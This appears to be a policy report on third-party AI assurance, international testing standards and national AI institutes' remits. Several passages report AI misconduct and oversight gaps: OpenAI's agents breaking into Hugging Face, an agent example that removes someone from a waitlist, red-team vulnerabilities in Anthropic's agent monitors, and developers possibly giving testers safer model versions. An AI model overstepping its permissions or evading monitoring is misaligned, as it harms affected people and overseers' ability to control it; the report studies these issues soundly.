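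### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made implants under European rules that had each manufacturer choose and pay a "notified body", a private certifier approved by a national government. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which examined its quality system and design documents but did not test the implants. PIP then filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder to prison.

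According to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. The court ruled that European law imposed no general duty to do either, or to make unannounced visits, unless there was evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory.

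The hospital could face the same problem with a certificate for AI management, which does not cover the chatbot's answers. Advance notice is also a risk in AI, because a developer could give the tester a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues report that testers have little ability to verify when a model changes, and that when demand was high, providers have sometimes substituted weaker versions without telling them. These substitutions seem meant to save computing power rather than to defraud anyone, but a dishonest company could exploit the same difficulty in verifying changes.

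Audits in general have a poor record of catching deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier developers and consider the top two impossible for now. Only the highest level would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company.

An ordinary chatbot is easier to check than an implant. A surgeon could not analyse the silicone before each operation, but a hospital can test the chatbot it actually uses at any time, without warning the supplier. These tests can catch wrong answers about medicines, but they would not reveal how the underlying model behaves without its safeguards or how the developer uses it internally.

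### How independent AI assessments are

No one appears to have repeated the Gujarat experiment with AI testers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research into how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgement. Most of the evidence describes the conditions evaluators work under but does not measure how much those conditions distort their findings.

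Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as they stood at the end of 2025. Most assessors could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days. They worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, which let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Companies often refused to promise not to train on the test questions. A model trained on them will score better next time without being safer.

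Many of the organisations that do this work are non-profits partly funded by philanthropy. But an evaluator that accepts no fee still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, so it may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the developer. Changing who pays would therefore remove only part of the pressure on evaluators.

Several of the survey's 48 authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which gives them knowledge outsiders lack but also an interest in more and deeper audits. They relied on their own experience where they could not find published sources. They say evaluators may face pressure to soften findings, which is weaker evidence than a count of softened reports.

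*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator independent only if it can use its own judgement and publish without undue influence, can run and repeat its tests, and can keep working over time. In twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test but did not control the computers, funding and model access it needed never achieved more than partial independence. A small British testing firm that relies on free credits from a developer would have a similar weakness, because the developer can withdraw them. The twelve projects do not show whether dependent teams reported fewer faults.

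Developers have recently allowed some deeper assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two in which outsiders worked inside a company. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Anthropic still allowed the outcome to become public.

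The other assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their findings about what they saw therefore deserve more trust than any conclusion based on what they did not find.

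The chief executives of both developers then promised more embedded assessments. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and said it could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms give evaluators more control over what they publish, but the developers still choose which evaluators get access.

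Commercial testers of ordinary products seldom get that much access. British testing firms have told the government that they often struggle to get even basic information from their own clients. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write that third-party testers avoid an in-house team's conflict of interest but may lack crucial data.

Kim and colleagues want assurance to be constructive, with assessors working alongside developers throughout a project to reduce risks. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and report early signs that the method finds problems. A tester who works this way could be more useful to the hospital than one who lists failures at the end. But if the same firm then certifies the chatbot, it will be judging its own advice, as Arthur Andersen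 did at Enron.

Researchers can avoid a client's influence by testing a public product uninvited, but they may break the developer's terms of use and lose access or face legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "safe harbours", legal protections for outside evaluators. These would help evaluators find faults visible from outside, but would not help them test unreleased models.

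### The finding that 38% of tools were faulty

The British roadmap cites the World Privacy Forum's 38% figure for faulty metrics as a problem with the assurance tools on the market. But the original study, *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), concentrated on tools that governments and international bodies published or promoted, including questionnaires and written guidance as well as software. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives the number reviewed as 18, so 38% is about seven tools.

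Kaye and Dixon counted a tool if it mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic. One was the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law, under which a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates is a warning sign. The rule is useful as a rough screen for hiring in the United States. But if a developer in another country uses it to declare a medical system fair, a ratio of 0.81 could be falsely reassuring, because the system might still miss far more illnesses in one group of patients than in another.

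The 38% shows that a government can spread a bad method without any client pressing it to. It is not an estimate of how many commercial tests are wrong today, because the study ended in October 2023 and counted a tool that merely mentioned a measure the same as one that relied on it. It is also not evidence that fees corrupt testers, because most of these tools did not come from paid testers. Some of the tools and techniques came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build AI systems, so a company's preferences can enter a test long before anyone hires a tester.

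### When reputation, repeat business and liability work

Defenders of the usual arrangement argue, with some reason, that a tester has to protect its reputation. Brundage and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, an American company that tests consumer products. Manufacturers pay for its certification when shoppers avoid products without a trusted mark, and the mark would lose its value if certified products kept catching fire. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this did not stop false reports from becoming routine.

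Reputation works best when the people who rely on a report can recognise a bad one and influence whom the company hires next. If a toaster catches fire, shoppers can see which safety mark it carried. In Gujarat, the board distrusted the audits but mostly let plants keep choosing their auditors, so an auditor known for leniency could win business. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in markets with a few large audit firms, but they add that even in very concentrated US markets, reports were not reliable without oversight. Arthur Andersen lost its business after Enron collapsed, but this came too late to protect Enron's investors.

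The prospect of repeat business gives testers a reason to be strict if a group of hospitals chooses them and keeps hiring the firm that finds the most faults. If the supplier does the hiring, testers have a reason to do whatever pleases the supplier.

Liability can make a tester careful when a victim can trace the harm to a missed fault and the tester can afford to pay. Suppose a firm could save £20,000 by skipping a check of the chatbot's dosage advice. If skipping it creates a 1 in 20 chance of a £500,000 claim, the expected cost is £25,000, so the firm should do the check. Now suppose another £20,000 check looks for signs that a model could help someone cause a disaster, and skipping it creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of £1 billion in damage. The expected harm to the public is £1 million, but a firm worth £2 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only £2,000. It would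 save money by skipping the check even if a court were certain to hold it responsible.

Courts are also slow. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP implants in 2021, eleven years after inspectors discovered the fraud. Insurers could put pressure on testers sooner by inspecting their work before covering it, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have responded to the uncertainty about AI by excluding it from their policies.

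## How countries compete over testing standards

A tester's report is worth more if customers and regulators abroad accept it, and they are more likely to do so if there is an international standard. If a country's own method becomes that standard, its firms can get this wider acceptance without changing how they work.

### From a national method to an international standard

Singapore has already taken this route with floating solar farms. EnterpriseSG (2026), the agency responsible for Singapore's standards, describes how the country wrote a technical reference for these farms with help from Sembcorp, an energy company that runs a large one. The document includes lessons from building that farm. In February 2023 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) accepted the reference as the basis for an international specification, expected in October 2027. Once it is published, Sembcorp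 will be able to bid for foreign projects under rules that resemble its existing practice.

ISO and the IEC develop AI standards together through a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 voting countries, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and another 61 in development.

Under the joint ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026), a national standards body can propose a project. It nominates the project's leader and should supply a first draft or at least an outline. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve, not counting abstentions or votes against that give no reason, and at least five of those in favour must provide experts. If 30 of SC 42's 49 voting members cast votes that count, 20 can start a project.

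A working group then writes the text, and national bodies comment on it until the committee's chair judges that they have reached consensus. Consensus means that no important group still objects strongly to a substantial point, and it does not require unanimity. The draft of a full international standard next goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO applies the same thresholds to the final vote, which lasts two months.

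Every country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as China's or America's. A country's influence also depends on how early it acts, because the country that supplies the first draft sets the text that the others have to amend.

The procedure favours tests with a market. The *Directives* give the highest priority to projects with a significant effect on international trade, and committees have to keep checking that projects are "still market relevant". *Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, gives market need as an example of what a proposal has to show. A test for data leaks in chatbots easily meets that condition, but a test of whether a model would evade human control has few buyers and little effect on trade, so its supporters would have to argue that governments need it.

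### How trade rules and mutual recognition add force

An international standard is voluntary until someone requires it, as when a health ministry includes it in contracts or a parliament refers to it in law. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product should generally base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. Following the standard also makes it harder for other countries to argue that the rules are an unnecessary barrier to trade.

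A country can still demand more protection, but it may have to justify the difference. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a hospital robot than to a chatbot supplied as an online service.

Countries that share a testing standard can still refuse each other's test results. To get results accepted abroad, governments or accreditation bodies sign mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the other's approved testers. If a supplier sells its chatbot to hospitals in six countries and each country requires a local test costing £50,000, the supplier pays £300,000. With mutual recognition it might pay £60,000 for one thorough test, and could afford to enter a country where it expected to earn only £30,000. But a hospital in any of the six countries would then depend on the weakest tester that any of the governments had approved.

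Customers can make a standard commercially necessary even when no law requires it. Handshakes, a Singaporean data company, told EnterpriseSG that its security certificates may not let it charge more, but that it can lose a deal without them.

### Early movers and the cost of switching

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that international standard-setting is rarely a neutral search for the best technical answer, because most participants want a common standard but each prefers one close to its own practice. Those whose preferred standard is adopted carry on as before, while the others pay to redesign products, retrain staff and repeat tests.

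They argue that a country needs more than technical skill and a large market to shape international standards. Its firms also need to hear about a proposal early, while the text is still easy to change, and to agree on a position. European countries typically have one recognised standards body each, which informs firms about proposals and represents their views internationally. The United States has hundreds of competing private standards organisations, so American firms have tended to enter negotiations late or divided. In financial reporting the positions were reversed, because the United States had a single strong standard-setter and Europe did not. This contrast supports the theory, since the same countries did better or worse depending on how they organised each field.

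Asian countries now fit the theory well in AI testing. In Singapore, EnterpriseSG handles standards and accreditation and also helps companies expand abroad, while IMDA writes the test methods. South Korea's main contributor is ETRI, a state research institute. In November 2025, after more than five years' work, it secured publication of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems. ETRI said the result had turned it from a "Fast Follower" into a "First Mover". One of the two editors worked at ETRI. The other was technical director of a testing consultancy that ETRI counts among its start-ups and that will be selling advice on the overview if it is widely adopted.

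SC 42 has an American chair and an American secretariat, but these positions do not let the United States control the agenda. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records six requests to put new projects to a vote. The United States and Britain each objected to four, but the committee approved all six. One that both opposed had a Chinese editor, but the other three that the United States opposed had Indian editors, so this was not simply a contest with China. The resolutions do not include reasons for the objections, and the objectors may just have thought the proposals were poor.

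Private organisations can be early movers too. At the same meeting, SC 42 gave a formal role to MLCommons, an industry-backed non-profit that produces AI benchmarks. MLCommons cannot vote, but it can comment, send experts and propose projects. About a year later, it announced that two documents in the 42119 series referred to its benchmarks.

### A game between two exporters

A simple game shows why countries that want to agree on a test still fight over which one to use. Suppose Britain and Singapore each have a test for chatbots, and the tests protect patients equally well. A country earns 3 if both use its test and 1 if both use the other's. If they use different tests, foreign customers reject the results and each earns 0.

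| | Singapore uses the British test | Singapore uses its own test |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain uses its own test** | Britain 3, Singapore 1 | Both 0 |
| **Britain uses the Singaporean test** | Both 0 | Britain 1, Singapore 3 |

Once both countries use the same test, neither gains by switching alone. If both use the British test, for example, Singapore's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 by switching to its own. Both countries do better with either shared test than with different ones, but each country's payoff is 2 higher when the shared test is its own.

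If neither country knows what the other will do, they can end up with different tests. Let q be the chance that Singapore accepts the British test. Britain's expected payoff is 3q if it insists on its own test and 1 − q if it gives way, and these are equal when q is a quarter. The same reasoning applies to Singapore, so there is an equilibrium in which each country insists on its own test three-quarters of the time. They then end up with different tests five times in eight, and each earns 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it would get by giving way while the other insists.

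Moving first avoids this. If Singapore has already trained its testers and published its method, Britain earns 1 by adopting that method and 0 by using a different one, so it will follow. But early investment by both sides can prevent agreement. If Britain has also built a sector around its own test and switching would cost it 1.5, it would end up with −0.5 by following Singapore, so it will keep its own test and earn 0. A country with a huge home market has a different reason to refuse. If the United States could earn 2 from domestic customers alone, it would not accept 1 to gain foreign ones.

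The two countries could also choose a stricter test that takes longer and finds more dangerous faults. If both adopt it, the extra cost leaves each country's industry with only 0.5, but people in each country gain protection worth 4. The total for both countries is 9, compared with 4 under either of the original tests.

Negotiators' willingness to propose the strict test depends on the weight, w, they give to that protection compared with industry's earnings. They value the strict test at 0.5 + 4w. A trade ministry that counts only earnings sets w at 0, so it values the strict test at 0.5, less than it would get by accepting the rival's test. If w is below one-eighth in both countries, neither proposes the strict test.

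Between one-eighth and five-eighths, only the country that expects to lose the contest prefers the strict test. The country that is behind may therefore be the one that argues for safety, and its rival will suspect its motives. The likely winner would propose the strict test too, but only above five-eighths.

A government may prefer the ordinary test even if it cares about the public at home. Suppose half of the strict test's protection goes to people in other countries, as it might with a test for weapons risks. A government that gives full weight to its own citizens' safety but ignores foreigners then values the strict test at 0.5 + 2, or 2.5. If it expects to win with the ordinary test, it will still prefer that test, which it values at 3.

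The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the result. If foreign hospitals recognised the strict test as better and paid enough for it, exporters would compete to offer it. A large importing country could also require the strict test by law, since it would get the protection while foreign suppliers bore much of the cost. Still, the game shows that two governments can successfully agree on a common test without either proposing the better one.

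### Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

IMDA and EnterpriseSG said in April 2026 that ISO/IEC 42119-8 builds on Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, its starter kit for testing applications, and its sandbox. BSI's page inviting British comments on the proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, lists hallucination, toxic content, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data as risks to assess. Most of these are also in the starter kit.

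The project was well under way when Singapore publicised it. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISS, shows that voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025. Work began that September, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the equivalent entry from Germany's institute, DIN. The project belongs to a joint group of AI and software-testing experts, for which SC 42 had appointed a British convenor.

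Singapore presented the project to a wider audience when it hosted SC 42's plenary from 20 to 24 April 2026, the first in South-East Asia. IMDA and EnterpriseSG expected more than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies. They also arranged training with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for neighbouring countries, and a workshop for officials from 15 countries. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reported from the meeting that officials wanted standard-setting to begin earlier and testing frameworks to become stronger. Training more countries to take part is useful in itself, but it also introduces future voters to the host's methods.

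The proposed document would cover systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots, summarisers and tools that write code. It would explain how to assess their quality, including safety, through benchmarking and red teaming, and how to interpret and record the results. Red teaming here includes only attacks made through prompts, not other attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

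It would also describe what a good assessment has to cover without setting numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's promise of reproducible and comparable results. One tester could follow the document with 200 prompts and another with 2,000, and the first would be much more likely to miss a rare fault. But a single minimum would be too low for a medical chatbot or too expensive for one that recommends films, and a text without numbers will take longer to go out of date.

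The project is a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full international standard, although Singapore's announcement called it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. Under the *Directives*, a Technical Specification is an intermediate document that a committee can publish before it is ready to agree on a full standard. ISO lists the project at stage 20.00, the registration of a new project, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. If the time limit runs from September 2025, ISO and the IEC will cancel the project unless it reaches its approval stage by September 2028.

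Singapore's proposed specification depends partly on documents that Singapore does not control. It builds on 42119-7, a guide to red teaming for all types of AI that has a Korean editor and a target date of December 2027. It also draws on TR 42106, a benchmarking report that ISO/IEC (2026) published in July. Singapore therefore leads on generative AI within a framework that South Korea has done much to shape. The two countries compete for credit, but the shared series makes it harder for either to impose a method alone.

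AI products are changing faster than the draft. In October 2026, six months after the plenary, IMDA published its kit for testing agents. Chee reports that more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, helped develop it. AsiaOne describes the kit's four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and monitoring and retesting. A test of text alone would miss much of what the kit examines. For example, an agent could remove someone else from the waiting list for a gym class and then write a polite message confirming the class. Singapore's international specification may therefore describe an older kind of product than its domestic testers now handle.

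Severe risks are a small part of the proposal. It mentions that systems could be misused, and it cites AISI's Inspect software and the joint tests run by national AI institutes. A careful tester could use its methods to check whether a system would help with weapons. But the risks it names are mainly those of ordinary applications, and it gives industry demand as a reason for the work.

Secrecy also limits what any public standard can cover on severe risks. If a committee published its best questions about making a biological weapon, it would help people trying to make one and let developers train models to pass. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that the United States has had a classified process for benchmarking models since June 2026. SC 42 could not standardize a classified test even if every exporter wanted it to. A public standard could still specify how to choose experts, protect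 the questions and report uncertainty.

### Europe, the United States, China and Britain

The European Union relies on the size of its market. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the technical details. Once the Commission accepts a harmonised standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This gives foreign suppliers a strong reason to use it.

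International work can enter Europe by this route. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42102* (2026), an ISO/IEC draft on describing AI systems, went out for European comment between June and August 2026. But Europe does not adopt international standards automatically. European experts are writing their own standard for quality management under the Act, prEN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation focus on risks to its own objectives, while the Act concerns people's health, safety and rights.

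Delays in writing the standards helped delay the law's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. Parliament and the member states backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 39 of the Act could open this market to foreign testers. It allows the EU to authorise an assessor from another country to do the work of a European notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the assessor meets equivalent requirements. Britain has no general agreement of this kind with the EU, so a British firm would probably need a European subsidiary. Demand is also limited, because companies can assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves and need outside assessors mainly for some biometric systems and for products that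 already required one. The most capable general-purpose models fall under separate rules and a code of practice, so harmonised standards for high-risk systems will have little effect on how anyone tests those models for severe risks.

The United States tries to spread its methods along with its products. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export packages of American chips, models, security measures and applications, with the aim of getting American AI standards adopted worldwide. A foreign hospital that buys the whole package will probably find it easiest to use the tests that come with it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses the American AI institute, does much of the technical work. It published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, has drafted early texts for standards committees to build on, and began an initiative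 on AI agents in February 2026.

This approach depends less on winning votes at ISO and the IEC in Geneva. According to CEPA, OpenAI's Sam Altman has also called for a forum that sets standards under American leadership, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body. Such a body could move quickly and would have the best access to frontier developers. But it would give a few companies a great deal of influence over their own tests, and other governments might refuse to adopt its standards. CEPA warns that competing national regimes could leave developers with a confusing patchwork of rules.

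China takes part in international standards work and writes detailed rules at home. It hosted SC 42's first meeting in 2018, and Chinese experts edit several of the committee's projects. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for generative AI services that set numerical minimums, which Singapore's proposal does not. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. If people mark the answers, they must sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

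These rules make it clear what a company has to do, and regulators can apply them when it registers a public chatbot. But a chatbot could give up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, and the listed risks include political content that the Chinese state wants to suppress. Another country could copy the counting method without wanting to forbid the same answers, so it is easier for countries to agree on the method than on which answers should count as failures.

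Britain has concentrated on helping firms understand other countries' systems. In 2024 DSIT promised a tool that would define the main terms used in Britain and elsewhere and show how they relate. The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, explains to newcomers how standards are set and tracks relevant ones. A small testing firm can use it to find drafts that might affect its business while there is still time to comment. Büthe and Mattli think a good national system should do something close to this.

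In the game, a translation tool raises the payoff when countries use different tests. If a British report explains its terms well enough for a customer in Singapore to use half of it, each country might receive 0.5 instead of 0 when they disagree. The tool is cheap and does not force anyone to adopt a weak test. But shared terms do not make results equivalent, because two countries can both define "robustness" as keeping performance steady under difficult conditions and then choose very different conditions.

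Britain and Singapore are also cooperating on work that comes before formal AI standards. In June 2026 EnterpriseSG signed an agreement on this work with BSI and the Korean, Australian and Canadian standards bodies. The same roadmap tells Singaporean companies to "capture early-mover advantages". If the five bodies compare methods before any of them has much to lose by switching, they are more likely to choose based on quality.

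### When an early standard fixes a weak method

Common testing methods benefit safety as well as trade. If testers in London and Seoul ask similar questions and report the results in the same way, a regulator can notice when one of them keeps missing faults. When someone discovers a new weakness, every tester can update at once. Without a standard, a supplier can choose whichever private method makes its product look best.

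The first method to spread can become hard to replace, even when everyone knows a better one. Customers write it into contracts, and the testers who have learned it sit on the committee that decides whether to revise it. SC 42 also seems to be moving slowly on newer risks. In provisional lists from 2025, one of its groups included possible projects on AI agents in its plan for the next 36 months, but agents were breaking into outside organisations by July 2026. Another group listed a "potential AGI related topic" under five years or more, referring to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

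Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, quickly became commercially valuable, though it involves little examination of how a product behaves. The standard appeared in December 2023, but ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certifiers, followed only in 2025. Certifiers could therefore sell certificates for over a year before the committee finished the rules specific to their work.

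WPH Digital, a Singaporean company that supplies AI to other businesses, received its certificate in February 2026. It told EnterpriseSG that enquiries about its AI services had since grown by about 30%, and that it expected this business to grow by more than 50% over three years. Nobody has shown how much of the growth in enquiries would have happened without the certificate. EnterpriseSG says the certificate gives customers confidence that WPH's systems are "tested with guardrails", but the audit behind it covers procedures rather than a chatbot's answers.

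A management standard can apply to a bank as well as a hospital, still applies when a company changes its AI model, and can require the company to name the person who must act on a bad test result. But it does harm when buyers treat it as a substitute for testing the product. This is tempting because the certificate is internationally recognised and no product test for chatbots yet has the same standing.

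The Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, grew out of separate American, Canadian and European criteria and became an ISO/IEC standard in 1999. A manufacturer states which security features its product has, a licensed laboratory checks them, and a national authority issues a certificate that other member countries recognise. Higher assurance levels require more design evidence and testing.

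The scheme spared companies from repeating the same evaluation in every country, but certification was slow. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and received its certificate in October 2002. The evaluation requirements were written for systems whose users were well managed and not hostile, so they did not suit a computer connected to the internet. The delay would matter even more for AI. If a developer updates its model every three months and certification takes nine months, the tested version will be three updates old when it is certified.

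Until 2014, members of the scheme accepted one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. That year they generally limited recognition to the first two levels, unless the evaluation followed a jointly agreed profile for that type of product. They wanted results that were quicker, cheaper and easier to reproduce. A simpler evaluation that many products complete may improve security more than a demanding one that few manufacturers attempt. But companies that paid for a more demanding evaluation could no longer count on other countries to recognise the extra work. A smaller group of European governments continued to accept one another's certificates at higher levels, especially for products such as smart cards, where they had the expertise to check the work and a shared interest in having it done.

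## What national AI institutes are instructed to do

Public standards leave out the most sensitive tests, and ordinary customers have little reason to pay for them. Governments have given much of this testing to national AI institutes, which are publicly funded and can study dangers that no buyer asks about. Their instructions partly determine whether they do, and many governments also want their institutes to help industry or speed up AI adoption.

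### Nine remits compared

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), an unusually detailed founding document, sets out the institute's mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, do basic research on safety and share what it learned. It would not regulate companies, declare any system safe or decide whether a developer could release a model. Ministers also told it to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not do, a response to the worry that the market neglects severe risks.

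AISI had economic purposes too. It was meant to encourage adoption by making advanced AI safer, and to support private assurance firms without competing with them. But ministers left policy staff elsewhere in DSIT to do two openly promotional jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. AISI therefore never had to promote AI directly, although it answered to the same minister as the staff who did.

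The table compares AISI with eight other institutes. The risks listed come from remits, launch announcements and early guidance, so they show what each government emphasised, but an institute may also work on other risks.

| Institute | Parent body | Legal powers over companies | Budget | Named risks | Help for industry or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cabinet Office | None; relies on developers' goodwill | About $80m (£60m) a year | Weapons, cyber attacks, crime, loss of control | Encourage adoption, support assurance firms |
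| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements | $10m a year | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign backdoors | Resist foreign regulation, secure US dominance of standards |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | Within the agency's budget | Harmful or false output, unfairness, privacy, security | Help businesses use AI safely |
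| South Korea | ETRI, under the science ministry | None, but the AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis | Within ETRI's budget | Technical failures, misuse, loss of control | Help Korean firms compete abroad |
| Singapore | A centre at Nanyang Technological University that IMDA helps to fund | None | S$50m for the host centre, announced in 2022 | Unsafe answers across languages, unreliable applications | Support standards and trusted use |
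| Canada | Innovation ministry | None | C$50m over five years | Disinformation, cyber security breaches, election interference | Encourage responsible adoption |
| France | Prime minister's defence secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | None of its own; supports regulators | Shared among existing bodies | Threats to national security, unreliable models | Support innovation |
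| India | Electronics and IT ministry | None | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Bias, deepfakes, privacy | Belongs to a programme for building an Indian AI industry |
| Australia | Industry ministry | None; advises regulators | A$29.9m at launch | Dangerous capabilities, harms from AI in use | Parent department also promotes adoption |

None of the nine institutes can force a developer to hand over a model. Most answer to ministries that are also responsible for economic growth. The South Korean institute is part of ETRI, which has been very active in writing test standards. Its first director said at the launch that it was a partner for Korean companies, not a regulator, and would reduce the risks that hold them back in world markets. The July 2026 reorganisation moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, so it is now further from an industry ministry than most of the others.

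The British and South Korean governments explicitly name loss of control in their institutes' instructions. The American government tells its testers to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. That wording is sensible if it keeps scientists from studying imaginary risks, but dangers from future models are harder to demonstrate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American officials could reasonably argue that AI acting outside its instructions is also a demonstrable risk.

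### From safety to security in Britain

The 2023 paper listed four areas for AISI's early evaluations: "dual-use" capabilities, the strength of a system's safeguards, loss of control, and "societal impacts". Dual-use capabilities can serve harmful as well as useful purposes. Societal impacts include biased output, discrimination, invasion of privacy, psychological harm and damage to democracy.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would work more closely with defence scientists and the national cyber security agency, and would no longer focus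 on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and in his statement to the UK Parliament he said the new name better matched what the team had always focused on. That is wrong about the written remit, since the 2023 paper listed both biased output and systemic discrimination, but it describes the institute's practice more accurately. By early 2024 the UK government was already reporting pre-release tests of advanced systems for potentially harmful capabilities, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in 2025 that the institute had focused on security from the start.

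The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the renaming as a sign of a broader mandate covering both safety and security, but the 2023 paper had already put both in scope. AISI's written remit now includes crime and no longer includes bias.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge, with its four small grants, ended the following month, which left the subject mainly to assurance. This is a clear case of a government moving a risk from a public institute towards the market, where a job applicant wrongly rejected by software cannot order a bias audit. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute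 said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

The press release listed weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child abuse but left out loss of control. Kyle restored it in his letter to the committee, warning that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Loss of control has since become more prominent. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI was helping to plan the response to AI agents that cause serious harm, and that the government might strengthen a cyber security bill to deal with loss of control.

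AISI's published work mostly supports the claim of continuity. CEPA reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found over a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Some social research also continued. In December 2025 *Science* published a study led by AISI researchers, with nearly 77,000 participants, of how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Persuasion had been on the 2023 list and stayed in the programme, so the cut was narrower than the change of name suggested.

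### Three names for the American centre

When the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it wanted standards for the safety, security and testing of models, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and places where researchers could test for new risks. The institute became part of NIST.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also received several jobs concerning America's position in the world: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, searching foreign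 systems for hidden backdoors, tracking international competition, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards.

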